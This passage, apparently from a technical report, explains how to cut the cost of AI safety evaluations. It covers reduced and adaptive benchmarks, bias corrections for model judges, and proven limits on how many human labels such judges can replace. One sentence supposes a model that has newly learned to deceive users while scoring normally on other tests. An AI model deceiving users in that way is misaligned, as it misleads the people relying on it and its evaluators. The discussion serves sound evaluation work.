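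Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used this theory to shrink MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions. They grouped similar questions based on earlier models' results, picked one question to represent each group, and weighted it by the group's size. A new model answers only these questions, and the fitted formula predicts its results on the rest. With 100 questions, the average error was under 2 percentage points.

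A random sample would not need all 14,000 questions either, so the saving from curation is much smaller than 140-fold. For a model that scores 70%, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.7 points, and about 370 would bring it down to 1.9. The curated questions therefore match the accuracy of nearly four times as many random ones, which is still useful.

An adaptive test chooses different items for each model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated item difficulties from the results of 102 models. Their method starts with one item, updates its estimate of the new model's ability after each answer, and then picks the remaining item that is most informative for a model of that ability. They tested the method on six benchmarks with six models at many points during training. The table compares it with random items scored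 by simple accuracy, and lower numbers are better. Ranking error is the average gap between a model's predicted and actual rank on a different test of the same ability, and fluctuation is how much scores jump between successive points in training.

| Items | Ranking error, random | Ranking error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
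| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptive items did better than 500 random ones on both measures. On MMLU alone, Hofmann and colleagues report better results with one-fiftieth as many items. A random set of 100 MMLU questions also contained an average of 0.75 with the wrong answer marked as correct, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. Evaluators can also stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough, which in one case took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

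These savings are harder to achieve when people do the scoring. A rater has to score each answer before the method can choose the next item, which is practical for a two-minute rating but slow for an hour-long one. The method also needs results from earlier models, which are cheap to collect for MMLU because it has an answer key. If people scored 1,000 items for each of 102 models at $5 a rating, those results alone would cost $510,000. A developer with fewer past models could spend less, but its estimates of item difficulty would be less reliable.

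An ability score can show that one model is safer than another on a particular scale, but it does not give a failure rate. To estimate how often the model fails, the evaluator has to convert the score back into expected results on the full test. That conversion depends on the fitted formula being right for items the new model was not tested on.

### New models and old patterns

All these methods assume that new models succeed and fail on items in much the same pattern as old ones. If every past model that answered question A correctly also answered question B correctly, a reduced test might drop B as redundant. The test would then miss the failure of a differently trained model that can answer A but not B. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that such patterns can change over time.

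In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods for predicting a model's benchmark score from a subset of the items. They used 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one experiment, they randomly split the models into a group used for fitting and a group whose scores they predicted. In another, they fitted each method to the weakest half of models and predicted the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a developer tests its newest model. The table shows the average error in percentage points with 50 items per model.

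| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Best method for similar models | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Best-performing tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method that worked best on similar models tries 10,000 random subsets and keeps the one from which a regression best predicts the full score. On stronger models, its error was nearly three times that of a random sample. Using 200 items instead of 50 reduced its error only to 11.1 points, while the random sample's fell to 2.0. Most of the method's remaining error is bias. A regression fitted to weak models would probably pull a stronger model's estimated score down towards theirs, which would be dangerous in a test of, say, skill at cyberattacks.

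The tinyBenchmarks method degraded less, losing its advantage over random sampling but not becoming much worse than it. Only the corrected sample still beat random sampling on average. This method uses older models' results to predict the new model's score on every item, then adjusts for how wrong those predictions were on a random sample. Evaluators can apply the same idea to a model judge's scores, and can also use those scores to choose which items people label.

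The correction saved little on stronger models. Its error was 4.0 points with 50 items, while a random sample of 100 had an error of 3.1. For similar models, Zhang and colleagues report an average error of 2.7 points for the best method with 50 items, against 3.3 for a random sample of 100. These averages don't support their claim that doubling the random sample beats every method for such models.

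Hofmann and colleagues tested their adaptive method in a more favourable setting, since their partly trained models probably fell within the ability range of the 102 models used for fitting. They acknowledge that the method would have trouble with a model better than all 102. Items that no earlier model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't rank them, and they recommend refitting the difficulties regularly. Safety tests also have the opposite problem, because an item that no earlier model failed looks uninformative and a reduced test will tend to leave it out, even if the newest model would fail it.

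A developer could reasonably use a reduced test to compare successive versions of the same model, because the old patterns are likely to hold. A random sample is safer for a claim about a new, more capable model, though it needs more ratings.

Some recent work tries to avoid running whole tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts models' scores across 133 benchmarks and tries to estimate when those predictions are reliable. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) considers the case where a model has answered no questions from a test, so its score must be predicted from its answers on other tests and other models' answers on this one. These predictions could help a developer decide which tests to run first. They would be poor grounds for skipping a deception test, because a model that had newly learned to deceive users could score the same on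 the other tests as one that had not.

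## Combining model judges with a few human labels

The methods above save money by scoring fewer items. Evaluators can also have a model judge score thousands of items, then use a few human labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias.

### Why a high agreement rate is not enough

Evaluators usually justify a model judge by reporting its agreement rate, the share of items on which it matches the ground-truth label. A judge with 90% agreement overstates the failure rate by 10 percentage points if all its mistakes are false alarms, understates it by 10 points if they are all missed failures, and estimates it correctly if the two kinds are equally common. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that, in general, an agreement rate of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction.

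The bias can also differ from one model to the next. With 90% agreement, a judge could make one model look 10 points worse than it is and another 10 points better, so 90% agreement guarantees a correct ranking only if the true rates differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by a few points. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, ranking them reliably would take more than 99% agreement for every model.

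A judge can systematically misrank models that are more accurate than it is. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, while model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 10 more. The true scores are 85 for A and 90 for B. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95 and B scores 90, because a model loses a point on every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. In a more realistic test on MMLU, Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate as the judge and ranked the top ten models badly out of order.

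Statistical tests on uncorrected scores can mislead even when agreement is high. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with no real difference. With ratings on a scale, false findings were most common when agreement, by several common measures, was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". The error rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. A plausible explanation is that an inconsistent judge's noise hides its bias, while a consistent judge repeats its bias often enough for it to look like a real effect. With yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced false findings but never eliminated them.

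A single agreement figure can also hide large differences between kinds of item. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement) across 21 aspects of empathic communication.

### Biases in current judges

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias, the effect of answer order, has almost disappeared from the newest judges. It found none in the five language models from 2026 that it tested. All five still had a verbosity bias, meaning that answer length influenced them. Emotional tone and appeals to authority also affected their verdicts.

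The direction of a bias can depend on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most models favoured longer answers but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones, so changing the judge could raise or lower the score of a model that writes long answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which covers judges that assess images as well as text, still found position bias, an even stronger verbosity bias and a tendency for models to favour their own outputs.

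Adding more judges may not help much, because different judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites an experiment on grading against written criteria that looked at the most confident errors of an automated judge called Jev. About 96% of the language models' verdicts on those items matched Jev's wrong answer.

Evaluators can reduce some of these biases by writing better instructions, but they are unlikely to find them all. They can apply the two corrections below without knowing why a judge errs.

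### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that medical researchers use for imperfect diagnostic tests. It has three steps:

1. Run the judge on a large set of items and record j, the share it marks as failures.
2. On a smaller set with human labels, estimate s, the share of true failures the judge catches, and a, the share of acceptable answers it passes.
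3. Calculate the corrected failure rate:

f = (j + a − 1) / (s + a − 1)

Suppose a model fails on 10% of items, and the judge catches 80% of failures but also flags 5% of acceptable answers. The judge will then mark 0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 12.5%, of all items as failures. Its labels match human labels on 93.5% of items, yet it overstates the failure rate by a quarter. The formula gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, which is the true rate of 10%.

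In practice, the evaluator has to estimate s and a from limited human labels, and small errors matter. If the evaluator thinks the judge passes 97% of acceptable answers instead of 95%, the corrected rate rises from 10% to 12.3%. With N judged items and human labels on m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[ j(1 − j)/N + (1 − f)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + f² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + a − 1)²

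More machine scores shrink only the first term. A poor judge makes the denominator small, which enlarges every term. If the judge guesses at random, the denominator is zero and the correction fails.

Correcting a judge in this way can therefore be less precise than ignoring it and averaging the human labels. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge is worth using. If it is equally accurate on failures and acceptable answers, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time when the failure rate is 50%, and more than about 93% of the time when the failure rate is 10%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. None met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier test.

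### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error directly instead of estimating two error rates. The evaluator averages the judge's scores over N items, then adds the average gap between human and judge on n other items that both have scored:

estimate = (average judge score on N items) + (average of human score − judge score on n items)

Suppose the judge marks 12.5% of 10,000 answers as failures. On 200 other answers chosen at random, people find failures in 10.5% and the judge in 13%. The judge's rate on this sample is 2.5 points higher than people's, so subtracting 2.5 points from the original 12.5% gives a corrected estimate of 10%. The corrected random sample in the previous section works the same way.

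The variance has two parts:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

With thousands of machine scores, the variance they contribute is small. The variance from the gap between human and machine scores is smaller than the variance from human labels alone only if the gap varies less than the human scores do. If a judge always scored exactly 10 points too high, the gap would be the same for every label and the error could be fully corrected. A judge with no average bias but many random errors could make the estimate worse than using the human labels alone.

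A tuned version avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = (average human score on n items) + λ × (average judge score on N items − average judge score on n items)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary version, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The weight that minimises the variance is:

λ = Cov(human, judge) / [ (1 + n/N) × Var(judge) ]

The benefit then depends on ρ, the correlation between human and judge scores. The sample efficiency factor, which is how many times more human labels one would need for the same precision without the judge, is:

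1 / (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

With 200 human labels, 10,000 judged items and a ρ² of 0.5, the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.5/1.02), or 1.96, so the 200 labels are worth about 392. They would be worth 343 with only 1,000 judged items and 400 with an unlimited number, so most of the benefit comes from the first thousand or so machine scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor often cannot exceed 2 for the newest models.

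Arawjo suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. The formula also assumes a reasonable number of labels, because the evaluator must estimate λ from them. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels.

Both versions require humans to label a random sample of the logs. If raters label only the shorter logs, and the judge is more accurate on those, the correction will be too small. A similar error occurs if raters secretly use a chatbot to produce their labels. If 30% of the "human" labels copied the judge's, the gap in the example would shrink from −2.5 to −1.75 points, and the estimate would be 10.75%.

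### Which correction to use

The table shows each method applied to the judge described above, which catches 80% of failures and flags 5% of acceptable answers. The true failure rate is 10%, and the evaluator has 200 randomly chosen human labels and 10,000 machine scores.

| Method | Average estimate | Margin at 95% confidence | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 12.5% | ±0.6 points | None, because of its bias |
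| Human labels alone | 10% | ±4.2 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% | ±4.6 points | 166 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | ±3.6 points | 270 |
| Tuned version (λ of about 0.6) | 10% | ±3.1 points | 366 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds generally for yes-or-no labels in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. The tuned version has the lowest variance, followed by ordinary prediction-powered inference and then Rogan–Gladen. In their simulations with judges that were right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned version's.

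They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. For the correction, the researchers used a random 10% of the human votes (41 to 49 labels). They repeated this 1,000 times and checked how often each method's 90% interval contained the true rate.

| Method | Average width of 90% interval | How often it contained the true rate |
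|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | Not comparable | From nearly always to never |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points | 100% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35–44 points | Slightly above 90% |
| Tuned version | 27–30 points | About 90% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval of 76 points or more is useless, since a win rate can only lie between 0 and 100%. The tuned version also appears to have gained nothing from these model judges, because the ordinary formula would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points from the human labels alone. The judges predicted human preferences poorly, and the newer GPT-5.2 was not consistently better than GPT-4o-mini.

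Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often reuse old ones, and the model being tested may fail more or less often than the model the labels came from. Suppose the old model fails 30% of the time and the judge marks 27.5% of its outputs as failures, which is 2.5 points too low. If the judge marks 12.5% of the new model's outputs as failures, adding 2.5 points gives 15%, but the true rate is 10%. Rogan–Gladen gives 10% because the judge's two error rates are the same for both models.

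That last assumption may be wrong, however. If the new model's failures are subtler and the judge catches only half of them, it will flag 9.5% of outputs, and Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates will adjust this to 6%. An evaluator would conclude that the model was much safer than it is. For a safety claim about a new model, it would be better to buy fresh labels on a random sample of that model's outputs and use the tuned version. Rogan–Gladen is more useful for routine monitoring, where the judge and the kind of failure stay the same but the failure rate changes.

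### What share of items people should label

An evaluator can reach the same precision with many human labels and few machine scores, or the reverse. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the cheapest mix for ordinary prediction-powered inference. The judge scores every item, and a person also labels each item with probability p. The best value is:

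p = √( (c_judge / c_human) × MSE / (Var − MSE) )

Here c_judge and c_human are the prices of one judge score and one human score, Var is the variance of the human scores, and MSE is the average squared difference between the judge and human scores. For yes-or-no labels, MSE is the share of items on which the two disagree. If the formula gives a value above 1, or if MSE is at least as large as Var, humans should label every item.

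Suppose a model passes half the items, so Var is 0.25, and the judge disagrees with people on 10%. A human label costs $5 and a machine score costs 5 cents. Then p is √(0.01 × 0.10 / 0.15), or about 8%.

The variance of the estimate with T items is (Var − MSE + MSE/p) / T. The next table shows several ways to match the precision of 1,000 human labels, based on this formula.

| Share people label | Items judged | Human labels | Total cost |
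|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,600 | 412 | $3,090 |
| 5% | 8,600 | 430 | $2,580 |
| 8% (optimal) | 5,500 | 449 | $2,520 |
| 20% | 2,600 | 520 | $2,730 |
| 50% | 1,400 | 700 | $3,570 |
| 100%, no judge | None | 1,000 | $5,000 |

The optimal mix of human and model labels cuts the cost roughly in half, and having humans label anywhere from 5% to 20% of items costs nearly as little. An evaluator therefore needs only a rough estimate of the disagreement rate to choose a sensible share.

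Even if the judge were free, the evaluator would still have to spend $2,000 on 400 human labels. As the number of judged items grows, the required number of human labels falls towards a fraction MSE/Var of the original number, which here is 0.10/0.25, or 40%. The tuned version would lower this minimum slightly, to 36% if the judge's mistakes were equally common in both directions.

This makes a judge's accuracy more valuable than a low price. The table below compares the judge in the example with two others. One costs a thirteenth as much, which is about what a year of falling prices for machine work would produce on Epoch AI's trend. The other makes half as many mistakes but costs ten times as much. The $45 price of a label is close to the physician's price calculated earlier.

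| Judge | Total cost with $5 labels | Total cost with $45 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% disagreement, 5 cents | $2,520 | $19,500 |
| 10% disagreement, 0.4 cents | $2,140 | $18,400 |
| 5% disagreement, 50 cents | $2,670 | $13,200 |
| People only | $5,000 | $45,000 |

The expensive judge is slightly worse value when human labels cost $5, but it saves more than $6,000 when they cost $45, so an evaluator who pays for specialists should usually buy the best judge available.

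The calculation changes if the items are expensive. In the earlier example, each agent run cost $90 in computing and $10 to rate. The evaluator has to pay for a run before the model can judge it, so the price of every machine score includes the $90, and the formula gives a p above 1. A person should rate every run, because extra runs scored only by the model would cost far more than they are worth.

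### Planning the number of human labels

Evaluators often start with a precision they need and want to know how many labels to buy. Kim treats this as a study in two stages. The judge scores all N items in the first stage, and people score a random subset in the second. The evaluator first calculates n*, the number of labels needed without a judge, then uses a pilot to estimate ρ². Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of human labels required:

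n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

If n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, using the model judge to score 2,000 items reduces the number of human labels needed to 65, and using it to score 400 reduces the number to 93. The number cannot fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many items the judge scores.

The same formula applies to physician labels. Without a judge, measuring a 10% failure rate to within 2 points would take 864 labels and cost about $39,300. With the judge from the comparison of methods, ρ² is about 0.46, and having it judge 10,000 items would reduce the requirement to 484 labels. The total would be about $24,300, including $100 for the judge and the same $5,000 for set-up.

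The plan depends on how accurately the pilot estimates ρ². A pilot of 30 items that gives a ρ² of 0.7 is roughly consistent with a true value from 0.47 to 0.85. If the true value were 0.5, the 65 labels in Kim's example would be worth only 126 instead of 200. The final interval would still be valid if the evaluator calculated it from the actual results, but it would be about a quarter wider than planned. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low ρ² or checking a range of values.

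### Sending people the hardest items

Human labels are more useful on items where the judge is likely to be wrong. In active selection, the evaluator sets a separate probability for each item that a person will label it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this probability should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on the item, up to a threshold above which people label every item.

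Suppose the judge in the cost example disagrees with people on 2% of easy items and 18% of hard ones, and each kind makes up half the test, so the average disagreement is still 10%. People should then label about 4% of the easy items and 11% of the hard ones. Matching 1,000 human labels would cost about $2,070, or 18% less than labelling both kinds at the same rate.

Averaging the gaps on the selected items would give a biased result, because hard items are overrepresented. The evaluator corrects for this by dividing each gap by the item's chance of selection, so a gap on an easy item with a 4% chance counts 25 times. Every item must therefore have some chance of selection, even when the judge's confidence is very high.

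Active selection has a cold-start problem, because the evaluator needs to know where the judge goes wrong before buying the labels that would reveal it. The evaluator can use the judge's own confidence to choose what to label, but people would then rarely check its confident mistakes, and the few they did check would have a large and erratic effect on the estimate. Another option is to use error rates from a similar, earlier evaluation. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this when comparing GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, and active selection needed about 40% of the usual budget, although they used another language model in place of human raters.

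When they had no similar evaluation from which to estimate the judge's errors, they had the expensive rater label the first 200 items and used those labels instead. At $5 each, the 200 labels would cost $1,000, nearly half the bill in the example. They still count towards the final estimate, but only the rest of the bill can be reduced. Labelling a fixed share of items at random consistently improved on using the expensive rater alone, and active selection did little better on some of their datasets, so a fixed share is a reasonable default for a first evaluation.

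A simpler alternative is to sort items into a few groups and label each group at a different rate. In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.8 in one group of 500 items and 0.3 in another. Matching 200 human labels takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total, compared with about 101 at a uniform rate. Grouping saved 12.9% in Kim's most favourable case, but barely more than 2% when the groups were more alike.

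A bad allocation can add many more labels than a good one saves. Labelling 150 items from the first group and 45 from the second gives the same precision as the 94 well-chosen labels. The total of 195 is almost as many as the evaluator would need with no judge.

### Using several judges

Evaluators can often choose between a cheap judge and a better, more expensive one. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the tuned method to several judges. The extended method, MultiPPI, estimates how each judge's scores vary with the human labels and with the other judges' scores. It then calculates how many items each judge, or combination of judges, should score within the budget.

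One possible result is a cascade. People and the expensive judge both score 250 items, the expensive and cheap judges both score 2,000 others, and the cheap judge alone scores 50,000 more. With every judge's weight set to 1, the estimate is:

(average of human − expensive judge) + (average of expensive judge − cheap judge) + (average of cheap judge)

The first term corrects the expensive judge using human labels, and the second corrects the cheap judge using the expensive one. Human labels still determine the final correction, but the expensive judge does not have to score all 52,250 items.

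Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested MultiPPI with 250 labelled items on three tasks and found that it had lower error than every alternative at every budget. On Chatbot Arena votes, the best of the simpler approaches was Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at low budgets and Flash combined with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at high budgets. Pro alone was never best, because its scores correlated no more closely with people's votes than Flash's did.

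In the second task, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical proofs after between 125 and 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made its scores correlate better with the true labels but did not generally make them less biased. An evaluator who pays for more reasoning may therefore need fewer human labels, but will still need some. In the third task, checking facts in biographies, the 95% intervals at the largest budgets contained the true value about 1 percentage point less often than they should have. This did not happen with 1,000 labelled items.

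Some evaluations produce a ranking instead of a failure rate. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to rankings based on people's choices between pairs of answers. The method can use a model judge's predictions without assuming they are accurate, and it calculates which comparisons people should label when the budget is limited.

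*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an evaluator who wants to estimate the quality of each individual answer should spend all the money for an answer on one judge, the one with the lowest price multiplied by the variance of its scores. A 1-cent judge with a variance of 4 would be better value than a 10-cent judge with a variance of 1. But this result assumes that every judge is right on average. A cheap judge that gave nearly the same wrong score every time would have a very low variance and look like the best choice, so the evaluator would first have to use human labels to check for bias.

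## How much model judges can save

Disagreement among human raters limits how many labels a model judge can save, and so do the judge's mistakes. Researchers have proved upper limits on the savings in both cases.

### Noise in the human ratings

In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues tested whether the automatic metrics of the time could make human evaluation cheaper. They combined metrics such as ROUGE, which scores an answer by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer, with 10,000 crowd judgements of machine-written summaries and answers. Using essentially the tuned correction described above, they needed only 7% to 13% fewer human judgements for the same precision.

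The metrics were poor at judging individual answers. In the question-answering data, 56% of distinct answers were correct but had a ROUGE score below 0.5. One system gave a good definition of onomatopoeia and scored 0.23 because the reference answer used different words.

A better metric would have helped, but only up to a point. Let γ be v_rater / v_item, the variance from disagreement among raters divided by the variance between items. Let ρ be the correlation between the metric and the average mark that a very large pool of raters would give each item. If machine scores are free and unlimited, the sample efficiency factor is:

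(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

A metric that tracks the average human mark perfectly has a ρ of 1, which gives a factor of (1 + γ) / γ. It could still be too generous by a constant amount, and the evaluator needs noisy human ratings to find that amount. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no unbiased method using the same metric can do better in the worst case.

The table applies the formula to two of their rating tasks and to raters who never disagree.

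| Human task | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | Perfect metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disagreement (γ = 0) | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | No limit |
| Correcting a summary (γ = 0.36) | 1.07 | 1.56 | 2.47 | 3.78 |
| Rating a summary's overall quality (γ = 1) | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 2.00 |

When people rate overall quality, even a perfect metric only halves the number of ratings needed. Having several people rate each item doesn't raise this limit, because with a perfect metric the precision depends only on the total number of ratings. Clearer questions can raise the limit by reducing disagreement between raters.

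Chaganty and colleagues also estimated these limits from their data. Existing metrics with noiseless raters would have given a factor of 1.42 to 1.69, and a perfect metric with real raters would have given 2.38 to 7.25. The second range looks too high because their stand-in for a perfect metric was the average of the same two or three ratings it was supposed to predict, so it shared their noise.

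Today's model judges are far better than ROUGE, but the limit from rater noise still applies because it depends on the human raters. The formula in the previous section accounts for this noise through the judge's correlation with the human labels. Noise in the labels lowers that correlation, so the two formulas give the same answer.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit that applies even if the human labels are perfect. Their argument covers yes-or-no scores, where a "right" answer could be a correct one or a safe one, and has three steps:

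1. No unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can have a sample efficiency factor above 1 / (1 − ρ²), however many items the judge scores. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones.
2. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most one half.
3. The factor is therefore at most 2, so the judge can replace at most half of the human labels.

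To see why the second step holds, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 10 mistakes. The most useful such judge would flag all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so only half of its flags would be correct. Its ρ² is 0.44 and its factor is 1.8. The factor approaches 2 only when both the model and the judge are almost never wrong.

Most judges that meet the condition save less. Let b be the share of answers the model gets right, p the share of right answers that the judge passes, and m the share of all answers that it passes. Then:

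ρ² = b / (1 − b) × (p − m)² / (m(1 − m))

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the judge passes 87% of right answers and rejects 67% of wrong ones. The judge then passes 81.6% of all items and is correct on 85%. The formula gives 9 × 0.054² / (0.816 × 0.184), or about 0.175, so the factor is only 1.21. An evaluator who would otherwise buy 1,000 human labels would still need about 825.

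A judge's rate of agreement with the truth is, by itself, a poor guide to how much it saves. A judge that passed a random 90% of this model's answers would agree with the truth 82% of the time and have no average bias, but it would save nothing. The saving is also tiny if the model correctly answers every question the judge does and a few more. In the earlier example, the judge answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and model A answered the same 80 and 5 others, which gives a factor of about 1.01. Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor cannot exceed 1.125 in such cases.

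Even halving the number of human labels cuts the total cost by less than half, because set-up costs stay the same. In the earlier example of 864 labels, it would save about 43% with physicians but only 11% with crowd raters, assuming the judge costs $100.

Dorner and colleagues checked their result on models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, which uses expert votes on chatbot answers, the factor sometimes came close to 2 with GPT-4 as the judge but never exceeded it. The factor often stayed below 2 even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it judged. Those models are now obsolete, but better judges alone do not remove the limit, because the models they judge have improved too.

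### When a judge can save more

The limit does not apply if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, for example when the judge has a list of facts that a good answer must contain. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the limit rises to 2 / ε. The next table assumes a model that is right 90% of the time and a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers.

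| Judge's agreement rate | Upper limit on factor | Actual factor | Human labels needed to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2 | 1.35 | 743 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.64 | 610 |
| 95% | 4 | 2.53 | 395 |
| 98% | 10 | 5.23 | 191 |
| 99% | 20 | 9.73 | 103 |

The last few points of agreement save the most labels each. Raising agreement from 90% to 95% saves 215 labels, and raising it from 95% to 98% saves another 204.

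In a safety test, the model's mistakes are its unsafe answers, so the savings depend on how the judge's error rate compares with the model's failure rate, and have little to do with which of the two is more capable. For example, FAR.AI's judge of jailbreak attempts was wrong on 11% of them, while the judge's published error rates imply that about 41% of the attempts had succeeded. That gives a savings factor of about 2.5. With the same error rates and a model that failed 1% of the time, the factor would be only 1.2, which is one reason rare failures are expensive to measure.

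Evaluators can also train a specialised judge. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people preferred one chatbot to another. They trained small judges on existing human votes from Chatbot Arena, each time leaving out every vote that involved one chatbot, and then tested the judge on comparisons involving that chatbot.

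| Judge | Human labels saved on Chatbot Arena | Human labels saved on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| Skywork-8B, before training | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, after training | 24.8% | 12.6% |

Training nearly tripled the saving on Chatbot Arena, and a small model outperformed GPT-4, but the best saving was still only a factor of 1.33. A likely explanation is that people's preferences vary and these judges predicted them poorly. The factor-of-two limit can't explain the result, because a judge only has to agree with people more often than each chatbot wins to avoid that limit, and two similar chatbots each win about half the time.

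The labels used for training also cost money. Arawjo warns that using the same labels to improve and correct a judge makes it look more accurate than it is, so an evaluator with 60 labels might use 30 for each. The judge would then have to double the effective number of labels in the second 30 just to match the original 60. Training makes more sense if the labels already exist or the evaluator will reuse the judge many times.

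Weaker models are easier to judge, so a company could use its best model to test the cheaper ones that it sells to most customers. The saving might be well above half. This would help with routine testing, but the company could not test its best model this way.

Choosing which items people label can also help, because the limit assumes that the evaluator picks them uniformly at random. Dorner and colleagues analyzed each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a judge might outperform the model it evaluates in some of them. The factor stayed below 2 in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, and it exceeded 2 in only six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4.

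Adaptive selection looks more promising, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1 suggests. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a method that chooses items for human labelling as results come in and lets the evaluator stop at any point. It needed the fewest human labels of the methods compared at target budgets of 500, 1,000 and 1,500, with the largest relative advantage at 500. Bad judges made the method less efficient, but its guarantees held even when the judges were biased or shared the same mistakes, because the guarantees depend on random selection of the human labels.

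A large panel of judges is less likely to help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that shared mistakes can leave such a panel with only a few effective votes. If the errors of every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.5, averaging 32 judges would reduce noise about as much as averaging two independent ones.

### What recent studies saved

According to Dorner and colleagues, studies of these corrections before 2025 rarely found gains of more than 50% in effective sample size, and none found a gain as large as 100%. Newer results are mixed.

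*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes work at Amazon to estimate what share of the top four product search results were relevant. People labelled results for 30 searches, and a model judge scored results for 60,000.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent human-labelled searches | Cost of judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.45 | 30 | None |
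| With Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | 40 | $79 |
| With Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | 48 | $946 |

Sonnet's judgments made each human label worth about 1.6 labels, but the 18 extra labels gained this way cost about $51 each. Haiku's judgments added 10 labels at about $8 each. Most of this spending was unnecessary, because Divekar found that judging 3,000 searches gave almost the same precision as judging 60,000. Judging 3,000 at the same price per search would have cost about $47 with Sonnet and $4 with Haiku.

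Human labels may be cheap enough to compete with model judges. In a separate test on a live search system, experts produced 100 labels in two hours. At $95 an hour, each label would cost $1.90, and 18 more labels would cost about $35. If labels for the 30 searches took no longer to produce, paying people would have been cheaper than using Sonnet even on 3,000 searches, though Haiku would still have been good value.

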